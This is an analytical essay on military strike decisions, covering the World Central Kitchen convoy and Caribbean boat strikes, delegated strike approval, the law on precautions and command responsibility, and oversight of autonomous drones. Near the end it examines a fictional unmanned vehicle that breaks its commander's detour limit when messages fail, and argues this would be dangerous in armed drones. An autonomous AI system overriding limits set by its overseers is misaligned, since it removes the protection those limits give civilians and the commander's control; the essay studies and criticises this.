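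Mendel also says that the vehicles had left their agreed route. Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026) repeats the claim from the military's final findings of August 2026. Binskin had already established that the brigade decided to attack before the vehicles turned south, so the turn cannot have caused the decision. The brigade had also never received the planned route, so it could hardly have noticed a departure from it.

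According to the final findings, several people at the warehouse were mistakenly identified as armed. Binskin describes real gunmen there, who left in a different vehicle, although a WCK worker wrote that night that the guards had "fake guns". WCK says the logos on the roofs were visible from the air, but Israeli investigators found that the drone operators could not see them at night.

Accounts also differ on who was disciplined. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) states that the chief of the general staff dismissed the fire support commander and the chief of staff, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command. Israel National News lists the brigade's humanitarian assistance officer instead of the fire support commander. This is probably a mistake, since both the original Israeli statement and Binskin's report name the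 fire support commander.

Defence sources told the newspaper Haaretz that the drone was a Hermes 450 and that it fired three missiles, according to CNN (2024). The Israeli outlet HaMakom also identifies it as a Hermes 450, by its Israeli name, Zik. A weapons expert inferred from the damage that the missiles were Israeli-made Spikes, and The Conversation treats this as likely but unconfirmed.

On 19 August 2026 the chief military prosecutor decided against a criminal investigation. *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the three countries called the decision shameful. In September, The Jerusalem Post wrote that newly leaked testimony raised further questions about why Mendel had only been removed from his post.

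#### Errors of information and of authority at the brigade

The convoy strike involved two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. The attackers did not know about the agreed movement, an error of information for which levels above the brigade were largely responsible. They also attacked without the division commander's approval, which was an error of authority.

If the brigade had asked a second time, the division commander might still have approved. The staff would presumably have told him that armed men had driven away from the convoy, and he would have needed to know more than they did to refuse. But his first refusal did protect the aid workers, and he seems to have based it only on the distance between the vehicles and the aid trucks. A superior who knows no more than the crew can therefore still prevent a mistaken strike by applying a stricter rule, provided that subordinates obey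 it.

A defender of mission command could answer that the brigade staff were not practising it, because they reinterpreted their superior's reasonably clear intent until it allowed what they already wanted to do. One senior officer at the brigade had also signed a letter in January 2024 calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza. Binskin left that matter to the military's top lawyer, but a division commander would want to know about such a letter before letting the officer who signed it make decisions about aid vehicles.

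### The boat in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 the American military attacked a boat that it said was carrying drugs. Two people survived and held on to the wreckage for about 45 minutes before a second strike killed them, according to The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025). Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike. The administration says all 11 people aboard died.

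A drone may not have carried out the attack. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that the military had used a secret aircraft painted to look like a civilian plane. The case is still relevant because a senior commander watched the target by remote video and chose whether to strike again.

Accounts of the orders Bradley received conflict. The Washington Post's *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say* recalls the newspaper's earlier report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a spoken directive before the operation to kill everybody on board, and that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with it. On 4 December Bradley told members of Congress in closed session that he had received no "kill them all" order. Members of both parties confirmed this to Pigliucci, FitzGerald and Drenon (2025), and Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies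 ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025) also reports it.

A third version may reconcile the other two. *Inside the tense moment an admiral decided to attack two shipwrecked passengers* (The Independent, 2025) reports that Hegseth ordered the force beforehand "to kill the passengers, sink the boat and destroy the drugs". A subordinate could read that as an order to kill shipwrecked survivors, although it is not one.

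The reason for the second strike is also in dispute. Two people familiar with the matter said the military needed it to sink the vessel (Associated Press, *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors, still launched follow-on strike*, 2025). Another source said the survivors had climbed back onto the boat and might have been salvaging drugs (Martinez, *New details emerge about controversial Sept. 2 strike on alleged drug boat*, 2025). Lawmakers who saw the video described two people who had failed to turn the wreck over. CNN (2025) reported that Bradley also told the lawmakers the boat was due to meet a larger vessel bound for Suriname.

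Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the Pentagon to publish the full video. Hegseth refused later that month. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said he had the answers he needed. Nobody had announced any disciplinary action, and Bradley had taken over all of Special Operations Command.

Bradley had three quarters of an hour, legal advice and a view of the survivors before the second strike, so neither haste nor lack of information explains it. If the strike was wrong, as its critics believe, the fault was in the standard he applied or the objective he had received. An objective of sinking the boat would have left room to pick up the survivors first, but if the objective was to kill the passengers, Hegseth had made the decisive choice before the boat came into view.

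### When commanders moved approval down

Four disasters are too few to show whether one arrangement causes more errors than another, but changes that affected thousands of strikes might show this. The best known of these came in Iraq and Syria in December 2016, when Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against Islamic State, let commanders closer to the fighting approve strikes that had previously gone through a central cell in Baghdad.

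Airwars, a British monitoring group, estimated that coalition air and artillery strikes killed at least 3,900 civilians in 2017, roughly three times its figure for 2016. The coalition admitted far fewer, about 1,400 for the whole war. More bombing explains only part of the rise in Airwars' count. According to the U.S. Air Force, coalition aircraft released 30,743 weapons in 2016 and 39,577 in 2017, an increase of 29 per cent, so by Airwars' estimates deaths per weapon more than doubled.

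But in 2017 the war also moved into the crowded old quarters of western Mosul and then to Raqqa, where Islamic State prevented civilians from leaving. Townsend blamed the rise on this kind of fighting. He had delegated authority largely because the battle for Mosul was too fast for the central cell. The delegation therefore coincided with heavier urban fighting, and the yearly totals don't show how much each contributed to the rise. Most of the weapons also came from crewed aircraft.

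One strike from that period shows how little troops near a target may know about the people inside. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof in western Mosul. At least 105 civilians died in and around the building. American investigators concluded that explosives planted by Islamic State had brought the building down, which residents disputed. Iraqi troops were fighting close by and could see the snipers, but neither they nor the coalition knew how many people were sheltering below.

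A single unit provides better evidence against delegation. In December 2021 the New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed drones and other aircraft in Syria. Low-ranking special operations soldiers could approve its strikes and often classified them as self-defence, which let them avoid slower checks. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had seen the military's classified data, said that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria was ten times what he had found in similar operations in Afghanistan. Other differences between the two wars may account for some of that gap, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by terrain alone. Officers in the chain of command complained about the cell's strikes at the time.

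The change in Gaza was larger and faster. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, hours after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack many more kinds of target and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, counted about 15,000 dead in roughly that time. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

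This order changed both who approved a strike and how many bystanders that person could knowingly endanger. A general with a limit of 20 would have approved many of the same attacks as a major with that limit. The deaths in Gaza are therefore strong evidence about the combined effect of loose limits, the amount of bombing and the density of the territory, but weak evidence about the effect of the approver's rank. Even under this order, a division commander kept control of the area around the WCK convoy. After the attack on the convoy, the chief of the general staff adjusted the rules on strike approval.

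The American loosening of strike approval in 2025 has the same drawback. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel said the Trump administration had also widened the categories of target. In the same year it ended a programme that mapped where civilians were before an attack. Official figures are a poor measure of the result. Zahn (2026) reports in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military admitted its biggest incidents of civilian harm in years for 2025 but did not account for dozens of other victims.

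### Seniority, proximity and time

Higher approval prevents errors only if the senior officer knows something the crew does not or applies a stricter limit, and only if his subordinates comply. The general in Kabul did not know more than the strike cell. The division commander in Gaza applied a stricter limit, which protected the aid workers until the brigade bypassed him.

People who claim that those nearer the fighting make fewer errors usually conflate being near the battle with seeing the target well. In Uruzgan, the Kiowa crew could see the target well, but the ground commander could not. Neither could the officers behind the other three attacks, who all depended on cameras. These cases support letting the person with the clearest view stop an attack, but they give much weaker support for letting anyone in the field choose whom to attack.

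Commanders and crews had more time than they probably thought. The Predator crew in Uruzgan watched the convoy for hours, and the Israeli brigade had followed the WCK vehicles for about half an hour. The brigade had just let the gunmen's own vehicle go because the gunmen would reach a building too soon. In Kabul the commanders thought waiting was dangerous because they believed a bomb might reach the airport within minutes. Their mistake about the target also made them misjudge the risk of delay, as happens when headquarters and crew share a false picture.

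A message to the right person might have prevented the WCK deaths, whichever level of command made the decision to strike. The office that coordinated aid knew about the convoy but had no direct line to its members. It reached the charity's headquarters in the United States, which then tried to reach a worker in Gaza by WhatsApp. Those exchanges seem to have continued after the drone fired. Binskin recommended assured real-time communications, markers visible at night and sharing the vehicles' GPS positions, none of which requires moving the decision to strike to a different level of command.

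### The strikes that nobody investigates

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they reveal little about how often an arrangement works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews ask headquarters to approve 200 attacks, 35 of which would kill civilians. Headquarters refuses 40, including 30 of those 35, and approves the rest. An inquiry into the five attacks that kill civilians will find that headquarters approved every one. A reader may conclude that approval is useless, although it cut the number of such attacks from 35 to five. The army also lost ten good targets because of the refusals, and no inquiry would look for those either.

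The record of delegated decisions has the same bias. When a pilot sees a child and steers his drone into an empty field, nobody opens an investigation. The division commander's refusal in Gaza is known only because his subordinates disobeyed him and attacked the same vehicles soon afterwards.

The attention a mistaken strike receives also depends on where it happens and whom it kills. Reporters could reach Ahmadi's house in Kabul within days, and six of the seven people killed in the World Central Kitchen (WCK) convoy held foreign passports, so several governments demanded answers. A family killed on a road behind the front in eastern Ukraine, or in a Syrian village held by Islamic State, was far less likely to get such attention. To learn which level of command makes fewer mistakes, an army would need to keep records of the requests it refused and the attacks its crews broke off, and compare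 them with the strikes it carried out.

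## Who answers for the means chosen

The main treaty rule on choosing the means of an attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It places the duty of care on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A sergeant who picks out a truck and steers a drone into it has clearly made a decision, but not every government wanted the rule to apply to someone of his rank.

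### The duty to take precautions

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) reprints and explains the article, which covers all five choices but does not always specify who owes the duty. Quéguiner was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war.

| Choice | Duty under Article 57 | Who owes it, according to the text |
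|---|---|---|
| Target | Do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective | Those who plan or decide |
| Target, if several offer a similar advantage | Attack the one that endangers civilians least | Nobody named |
| Drone and weapon | Take all feasible precautions in choosing means | Those who plan or decide |
| Timing and method | Take all feasible precautions in choosing methods | Those who plan or decide |
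| Abort | Cancel or suspend if the target turns out not to be military, or if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Nobody named |

The timing and angle of an attack affect the risk to civilians. In the Second World War, for example, Allied bombers hit factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In 1991 American pilots received advice on how to approach bridges in Iraqi cities so that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. Quéguiner concludes that a state need not buy the most precise weapons, but must use those it has when practically possible. A drone company with two sizes of charge should therefore use the smaller one against a truck near a farmhouse if it will stop the truck.

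Lawyers widely define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. In *Considering the Principle of Precautions*, Neuman (2017), a former head of the Israeli military's international law department who spoke for himself, argues that an officer responding to an immediate threat can do less to meet this duty than one who plans a strike in advance, because he has less time, less information and fewer advisers. But a commander who can watch a target live must use the video to check the intelligence that led him to it. A headquarters that receives drone video therefore has to do more to meet its legal duty.

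This flexible standard gives an army an incentive to leave decisions to people with little time and few advisers, because it could then face a lighter test. Article 57 offers some protection against this. An officer who gives a drone company its area, weapons and types of target is arguably planning its attacks, so he owes the duty as well. The article also requires constant care in all military operations, which Quéguiner takes to include manoeuvres and deployments. Deciding who may approve strikes near a village plausibly counts too.

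### Switzerland's battalion rule

Switzerland tried to keep the duty away from junior officers because it feared that the treaty's wording would burden them with heavy responsibilities that normally belonged to senior ones. *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (Gaudreau, 2003) quotes the Swiss reservation, under which the second paragraph of Article 57 was "binding only on battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". The information available to those commanders would be decisive.

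In a Swiss drone company, the duties in that paragraph would have bound not the captain and his pilots but the battalion commander, who might not have learned of the strike until the next morning. Gaudreau feared that the reservation greatly narrowed the group the article was meant for. No other state added a limit by rank, and none formally objected to Switzerland's.

The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Gaudreau quotes, supports a wider reading. A very large majority of the negotiating delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where lower-ranking officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The high command must therefore train even its low-ranking personnel to act correctly.

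Switzerland entered its reservation when it ratified the Protocol on 17 February 1982 and withdrew it on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005). Neuman also rejects a limit by rank. He thinks the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take a given precaution, who may be a soldier carrying out the attack.

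If the crew picks the target, the drone and the moment, it is deciding upon an attack and bears the duty for those choices. Delegation does not release anyone above the crew from their own duty, so the brigade still bears it for whatever it planned.

### The duty to call off an attack

A pilot who carries out someone else's plan still has a legal duty of his own. Quéguiner holds that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack falls personally on every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know. In April 1999 a NATO pilot launched a weapon at an enemy radar, then saw a church near it and steered the weapon into a wood. The pilot of a first-person-view drone can also divert it after launch, as long as the link works.

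The rule is harder to apply when the target is clearly military but civilians are nearby. Michael Bothe and his co-authors, in an early commentary on the Protocol, argued that individual tank drivers or pilots in a coordinated operation can't be asked to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. If a general wants every bridge over a river destroyed to stop an advance, the harm at one bridge may look excessive to the person attacking it, although it is acceptable for the operation as a whole. They concluded that criminal responsibility should then rest only with those who gave the orders.

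Quéguiner accepts the difficulty but argues that a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge can't assume that the planners allowed for them. The driver must at least pause to let them leave, or ask whether the order still stands. This seems the better view for drones, because a pilot often sees people who arrived after the staff finished planning.

According to Quéguiner, a crew that finds a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on its target must hold off, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation. It may not attack unless it receives an answer confirming that the target is military. Command by negation normally lets a crew go ahead if headquarters is silent, but the law reverses that default once the crew has evidence like this, even if jamming is the only reason nobody answers.

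### Treaty and custom

Gaudreau counted 160 states as parties to the Protocol in 2003. Ukraine ratified it in 1990, and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's 1989 ratification. The United States and Israel have not joined, so the treaty did not bind the forces behind any of the four strikes examined earlier.

Customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, fills most of this gap. The ICRC matches each duty in Article 57 to one of its customary rules, numbers 15 to 21. In its study of custom, it also concludes that nearly all of these rules clearly apply in civil wars, whereas Article 57 covers only international conflicts. Neuman agrees that custom requires some precautions but notes that states dispute its exact scope and wording. An American or Israeli pilot therefore has much the same duties as a Ukrainian one, but the details are more open to legal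 dispute.

### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of a war crime that he neither committed nor ordered. The factsheet ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains the doctrine, which has four elements:

1. Someone under the commander committed a war crime or was about to.
2. The commander had effective control over that person, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime.
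3. He knew about the crime or had reason to know.
4. He failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it or to punish it.

Effective control doesn't depend on formal rank. A brigade commander who lets pilots choose their own targets keeps effective control because he can still ground pilots or have them arrested. If jamming cuts him off overnight, he can't prevent a crime then, but he can investigate it in the morning.

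Courts have not always allowed for lost communications. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although he said that American attacks had cut him off from many of his units. The Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that the Americans were blaming Yamashita for disorder they had caused. Judges have since moved closer to Murphy's view. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not allowed enough for how hard it was for him to act against his troops in another country. A general watching his crews' live video could not easily use that defence.

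The sources of law define the required knowledge differently:

| Source | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | He knew, or had information that should have let him conclude that a subordinate was committing or would commit a breach |
| Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda; customary law | He knew or had reason to know |
| ICC, military commanders | He knew or, in the circumstances, should have known |
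| ICC, civilian superiors | He knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

According to the ICRC, the first three standards all essentially cover constructive knowledge, which means treating someone as knowing what he ought to have known. But judges have found a difference between them. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in 2001 that a superior must have had some warning information available to him, while ICC judges in 2009 read "should have known" as a more active duty to find out.

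That difference matters when a headquarters deliberately receives little of its crews' video. Keeping staff from meddling is a respectable reason to limit the video, but a commander who never asks about civilian deaths might be acquitted under the tribunal's standard but convicted under the ICC's. The standard for civilian superiors is the most lenient. It would apply to a defence minister who loosened the rules on strikes, unless a court found that he had effectively acted as a military commander.

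A superior's duty to prevent crimes is separate from the duty to punish them. Under tribunal rulings collected by Case Matrix Network, a superior who knew a crime was coming and let it happen cannot make up for this by punishing the culprit later. Prosecutors before that tribunal also do not have to prove that the superior's inaction caused the crime.

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent a war crime only if a subordinate commits one, and most strikes that go wrong are not war crimes. Under the ICC's statute, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker meant to hit them, and harming bystanders is one if he knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, but not mere negligence, as enough for an unlawful attack on civilians. A pilot who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an ammunition truck has therefore usually committed no war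 crime.

### Orders, obedience and discipline

A commander who orders an unlawful strike is directly responsible for it, and prosecutors need not show that he failed to supervise anyone. If a general approves a strike on a house knowing that only civilians are inside, the approval itself is the crime. Prosecutors can find more acts of this kind under directed control, because generals approve specific strikes rather than issuing only a broad statement of intent.

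The pilot answers for his own part. Under the ICC's statute, an order excuses a war crime only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. In 1921 a German court convicted two naval officers who had taken part, on their captain's orders, in firing on lifeboats from the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, because anyone in their position could see that shooting survivors was illegal. The second strike on the boat in the Caribbean raises a similar question, if the law of war applied there.

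Most orders to drone crews are nothing like this. A pilot told to hit a truck can seldom know that an informer lied about its load, and he may normally rely on the approval to strike. That approval doesn't cover what he sees himself, so it won't protect him if he fires after seeing children climb into the truck. A pilot who chose the truck himself can't cite an order for that choice, but he can still point to false information that someone sent him.

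Military discipline covers the mistakes that criminal law leaves out. An army can reprimand or dismiss someone for carelessness or for breaking a procedure without proving a war crime. Additional Protocol I also allows for both disciplinary and criminal responsibility when a superior fails to prevent a breach. But commanders decide whether to use discipline, sometimes in cases that involve their own approvals. After the Kabul strike, senior generals recommended no disciplinary action.

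Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, no matter who chose the means. A family seeking compensation should therefore not have to show whether the pilot or the general picked the target, but it may need a government willing to press its claim.

### One name or many

Delegation helps accountability because investigators know whom to ask. If a pilot alone decided to strike a truck, he can explain what he saw, what he took it for and why he didn't wait. A pilot who knows he will have to explain himself may also look more carefully.

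A pilot's superiors can use his freedom to choose the means to disown the result. Suppose a headquarters tells its crews to "stop all traffic" on a road and rewards them for every vehicle they destroy. A pilot hits a family's van after barely checking it. The headquarters can truthfully reply that it never ordered the strike and that its rules required him to check. The order and the rewards made the mistake more likely, yet only the pilot is recorded as having decided to strike. Command responsibility helps little if the strike was careless rather than criminal. An inquiry would have to treat the order and the rewards as separate decisions and ask who made them.

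Central approval usually leaves a better record, because the crew has to describe the target to someone who has to reply. It also spreads the decision among people who each did something defensible. Suppose an analyst reports that a truck is "probably" carrying ammunition, and the duty officer leaves out "probably" to keep his summary short. The lawyer clears the strike based on the summary, the commander approves it on the lawyer's advice, and the pilot obeys. The truck turns out to be carrying bread, and nobody in the chain decided to accept the risk that it held something other than ammunition.

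When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Quéguiner argues that there are as many levels of liability as links in the chain. Intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and commanders answer for wrong decisions made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. In principle that covers everyone, but each error may be too small to punish, such as a duty officer leaving one word out of a summary. An army can partly solve this by requiring one named officer to approve the strike after reading the original evidence, so that he can't blame the summary.

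Who is held responsible for a strike can depend as much on clear records as on the level at which the decision was made. The pilot will take the blame for a delegated strike if there is no record of the crew's orders. If commanders approved the strike themselves but nobody recorded who advised what, there may be no one to hold responsible.

### Whether responsibility can be delegated

The maxim in U.S. Army doctrine that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility is true of only some kinds of responsibility.

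The maxim is true of the duty to supervise. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, prevent breaches, and punish or report those who commit them. Commanders keep these duties when they delegate. The maxim is also true inside an army that chooses to enforce it, since a general may relieve a colonel whose pilots keep hitting the wrong cars, even if the colonel chose none of the targets.

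The maxim that a commander remains responsible for whatever his subordinates do is false as a claim about criminal guilt. The ICRC stresses that command responsibility is not strict liability, so a commander is not guilty merely because a subordinate committed a crime. Under the case law of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, even a guilty commander is not held responsible as though he had committed the crime himself. The maxim also omits the subordinate's own responsibility. A pilot who is allowed to choose the target has a legal duty to verify it, which he did not have in the same way when brigade headquarters chose the target.

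A commander who delegates keeps responsibility for whom he trusted, with what limits and on what information. He can fairly blame the pilot for a particular mistake only if he gave the pilot a decision he was able to make.

### When software chooses

These rules are written for choices made by a person who can understand an order and face a court, and software that picks a target can do neither.

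Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares an autonomous weapon with a soldier, who also makes his own judgements in battle. Basic training only begins a soldier's preparation, and the law requires his unit commander to continue it through further training, discipline and example. Corn expects field commanders to have no comparable influence on a truly autonomous weapon. They would have to accept "on faith" that it will follow the law, much as they would with a replacement straight from basic training, though even a new recruit, unlike the weapon, soon picks up a unit's habits.

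Corn concludes that the decisive steps to make the weapon lawful must come while people design, test and buy it. Those who order the weapon should define precisely what it is for and where it may not be used. He contrasts landmines with the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots at missiles approaching a ship. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian, but a fast, low-flying object far out at sea is very unlikely to be anything but a missile. Choosing where to use a simple enough device can therefore make up for its inability to judge what it is attacking.

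If Corn is right about who determines the weapon's behaviour, its developers and the officials who approve it should answer for more of the results. Existing law makes that difficult. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons, and Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say this duty arguably binds states outside the treaty too. But the duty falls on the state, and an engineer who writes bad recognition software is not a commander. Shifting responsibility from officers in the field to developers could therefore move it from people a court martial can try to an organization that nobody can try.

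Cherry and Johnson, two American military lawyers, see autonomous systems as less of a break with past practice. They compare such a system to a Marine platoon that knows its commander's intent and chooses how to carry it out within set limits. An officer can set an area and a time for either, but the comparison works less well for intent, because a sergeant can recognize that an order no longer makes sense and say so.

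In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) centres responsibility on the field commander. (This Miller is a U.S. Army lawyer, not the one who surveyed research on mission command for the Australian Army.) He points out that commanders have never controlled every pull of a trigger, and proposes using command responsibility to judge how much human control a weapon needs. A commander must be able to understand what the weapon can do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

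Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks on its own and misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander could use it only on stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep other vehicles away. Closer to a town, she would also need to mark places it may not fire on. If the weapon still could not reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles there, a person would have to supervise it or approve its targets.

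Critics object that an autonomous weapon might do something nobody could have foreseen, and that nobody would then be to blame. Miller replies that this can happen only once. A satellite-guided bomb may also go astray through an unexpected fault, and the commander who dropped it has probably broken no law. But she must then find out why it happened and act on what she learns. If she keeps using the weapon without doing so, the next failure is foreseeable. Such an investigation requires that people can reconstruct why the software acted as it did. If they can't, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

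His reply is good but too simple. Drone units may change their software every few weeks, and each version can fail in a new way. It is also unclear when two failures count as the same. A weapon that once mistook a tractor for a tank may next mistake a school bus for one, and a commander could say that both errors were surprises.

Error rates are a better test than first failures. Suppose trials show that a weapon mistakenly hits a civilian vehicle in one of every 200 attacks. Over 1,000 attacks in similar conditions, a commander should expect about five such mistakes, although she can't predict any single one. She can answer for accepting that rate on that road, and the officials who certified the weapon can answer for the rate's accuracy.

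Command responsibility also does not fit the machine exactly, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software can't commit one. Miller's proposal is more convincing as a standard for designing and using weapons than as a way to convict anyone. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on what the commander did herself, such as sending the weapon into a crowded town when she knew it could not tell cars from tanks. If crews retrain the recognition software at the front, they take on part of the developer's work, and an inquiry would have to examine the retraining too.

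### The records each arrangement needs

Nobody can apply these rules without knowing who chose what, and on what information. Each way of commanding needs a different record.

| Who chooses | What to record | What the record could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The crew | The order and limits as the crew received them; information sent to the crew; its reason for attacking; the video; the state of the link | Whether the pilot broke a limit or nobody had set one |
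| Headquarters, by approval | The request; the original evidence, including doubts; each adviser's view; the decision and its conditions; refusals | Where the mistake entered the chain |
| The crew, subject to a veto | When the crew announced the strike, when the message arrived and who was watching | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack |
| Software, within set limits | The software version and its test results; the permitted area, time and targets; sensor data; what the software took the target for; any human intervention | Whether the weapon failed or someone used it outside its tested limits |

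The crew's record is the hardest to obtain, because a pilot with one minute to act will not fill in a form. He could say one sentence into a recorder, such as "truck, two men loading crates, no one else in view", and the system could save it with the video. The recording would also show what he believed before he learned the result. Commanders should record their own orders just as carefully, since otherwise the only detailed evidence will be about the pilot.

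Someone outside the unit should keep the records, because they are of little help to a victim's family when the army that made them controls access. The Israeli military, for example, refused to hand over recordings from the World Central Kitchen strike.

Pilots who expect every recording to lead to punishment will say as little as possible. Aviation safety investigators deal with a similar problem by keeping their inquiries separate from disciplinary ones, and an army could do the same for honest mistakes. It could not extend that protection to war crimes, because commanders have a duty to see that pilots who commit them are punished.

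## Human oversight when the drone chooses part of the means

Armies usually delegate the choices in an attack to software one at a time. Which choices the software makes depends on whether people give it steering commands, a destination, an area to search, or an effect to achieve.

### From steering to effects

At the river crossing, a pilot steering an FPV drone decides second by second how it moves. If he gives the drone a destination instead, software plans the route, which is part of the method. If he tells the drone to search the east road for ammunition trucks until 06:00, software picks the individual truck and the moment. If the brigade tells a group of drones that no supplies may reach the crossing before 06:00, software could also decide which drone to send and what it should carry.

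| What people give the drone | Target | Drone and weapon | Timing | Method | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering commands | Pilot | People | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, while the link works |
| A destination | People | People | People | Software plans the route; a person may fly the attack | A person, if one takes over before the attack |
| An area and a kind of target | Software picks the individual object | People | Software, within a set period | Software | Software, unless a person is watching and has a veto |
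| An effect | Software | Software, from the drones available | Software | Software | Software, with the same exception |

Giving a drone more freedom can also leave its operator with less, because the decisions that remain with people may move to someone else. A pilot who steers his drone judges each truck himself. Once software judges the trucks, the most important human decisions are where to draw the search area and what counts as a truck, and a staff officer at brigade may well make them.

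Some FPV drones have terminal guidance, which mainly affects the decision to abort. The pilot marks a target on screen, and software flies the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link. The pilot still chooses the target, the weapon and the moment of attack. But if a child runs into the road after the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack, and the software probably can't identify the child as a reason to abort.

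In the multi-drone control system that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described in November 2026, the operator marks an area on the map only to tell the drones where to take their cargo, so the software does not pick a target. An official who says that "the operator sets the area" may mean a system like this one, in which a person chooses the target, or a drone that searches the area and attacks a target its software chooses.

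On a bombing raid, the Ukrainian operator, who takes manual control only at the end, would have to judge the target, the timing and the risk to bystanders in the final minutes, without having watched the scene beforehand. He can also fly only one drone at a time. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that six drones arrive two minutes apart and each needs three minutes of manual control. The second drone waits one minute, the third waits two, and the sixth waits five. He can prevent the queue by launching the drones further apart. If his commander wants more strikes per hour, the operator may rush each attack instead.

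### Can a machine be a subordinate?

The CSIS study of drones that accompany fighters examined who should direct those drones. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker, an American security scholar, considered which principles of mission command could apply to an armed robot. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reviewed his answers in *Meaningful Human Command* and changed four of them.

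| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mission orders | Mixed | Applies |
| Commander's intent | Mixed | Applies |
| Disciplined initiative | Mixed | Applies, inside set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Mixed | Applies, in the form of confidence in how the machine functions |
| Risk acceptance | Applies | Applies |
| Competence | Applies | Left out of the comparison |
| Mutual trust | Does not apply | Does not apply |

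Both agree that a machine cannot trust its commander, although a commander can have confidence in a machine that has performed reliably. Bunker's answers are mixed because he doubts that machines can cope with the uncertainty of a battlefield or share a commander's understanding of a moral problem.

Hepworth and colleagues support their more optimistic answers with a fictional story about an unmanned ground vehicle:

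1. A soldier is badly wounded, and the threat from surface-to-air weapons rules out a helicopter. The commander decides to send him to a field hospital in the vehicle.
2. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one through trees, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep ground.
3. The commander chooses the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify him with a recommendation.
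4. The track is dustier than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and tells him so.
5. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it has entered a dead zone and the message fails.
6. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

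The paper presents the detour as an example of mission command, because the vehicle put the purpose of the order above one of the order's limits. But the commander never said what the vehicle should do if he didn't answer. A sergeant might have known whether the 5 per cent limit was a rough preference or was there for a reason, such as a minefield beside the track. The vehicle had no way to tell, and its choice turns out to be right because the story is written that way.

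In an armed drone the same behaviour would be dangerous. If the brigade orders a drone to report before striking within 200 metres of the farmhouses, and the drone strikes anyway when it gets no reply, jamming removes the protection the order was meant to give the people inside. Whoever writes the order has to state, for each limit, whether the drone may ever relax it.

A story also cannot show that a machine would behave this way. The strongest evidence against the changed answer on shared understanding comes from Hepworth and colleagues themselves, who observe that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side. Nobody has formalized or even defined the machine's side.

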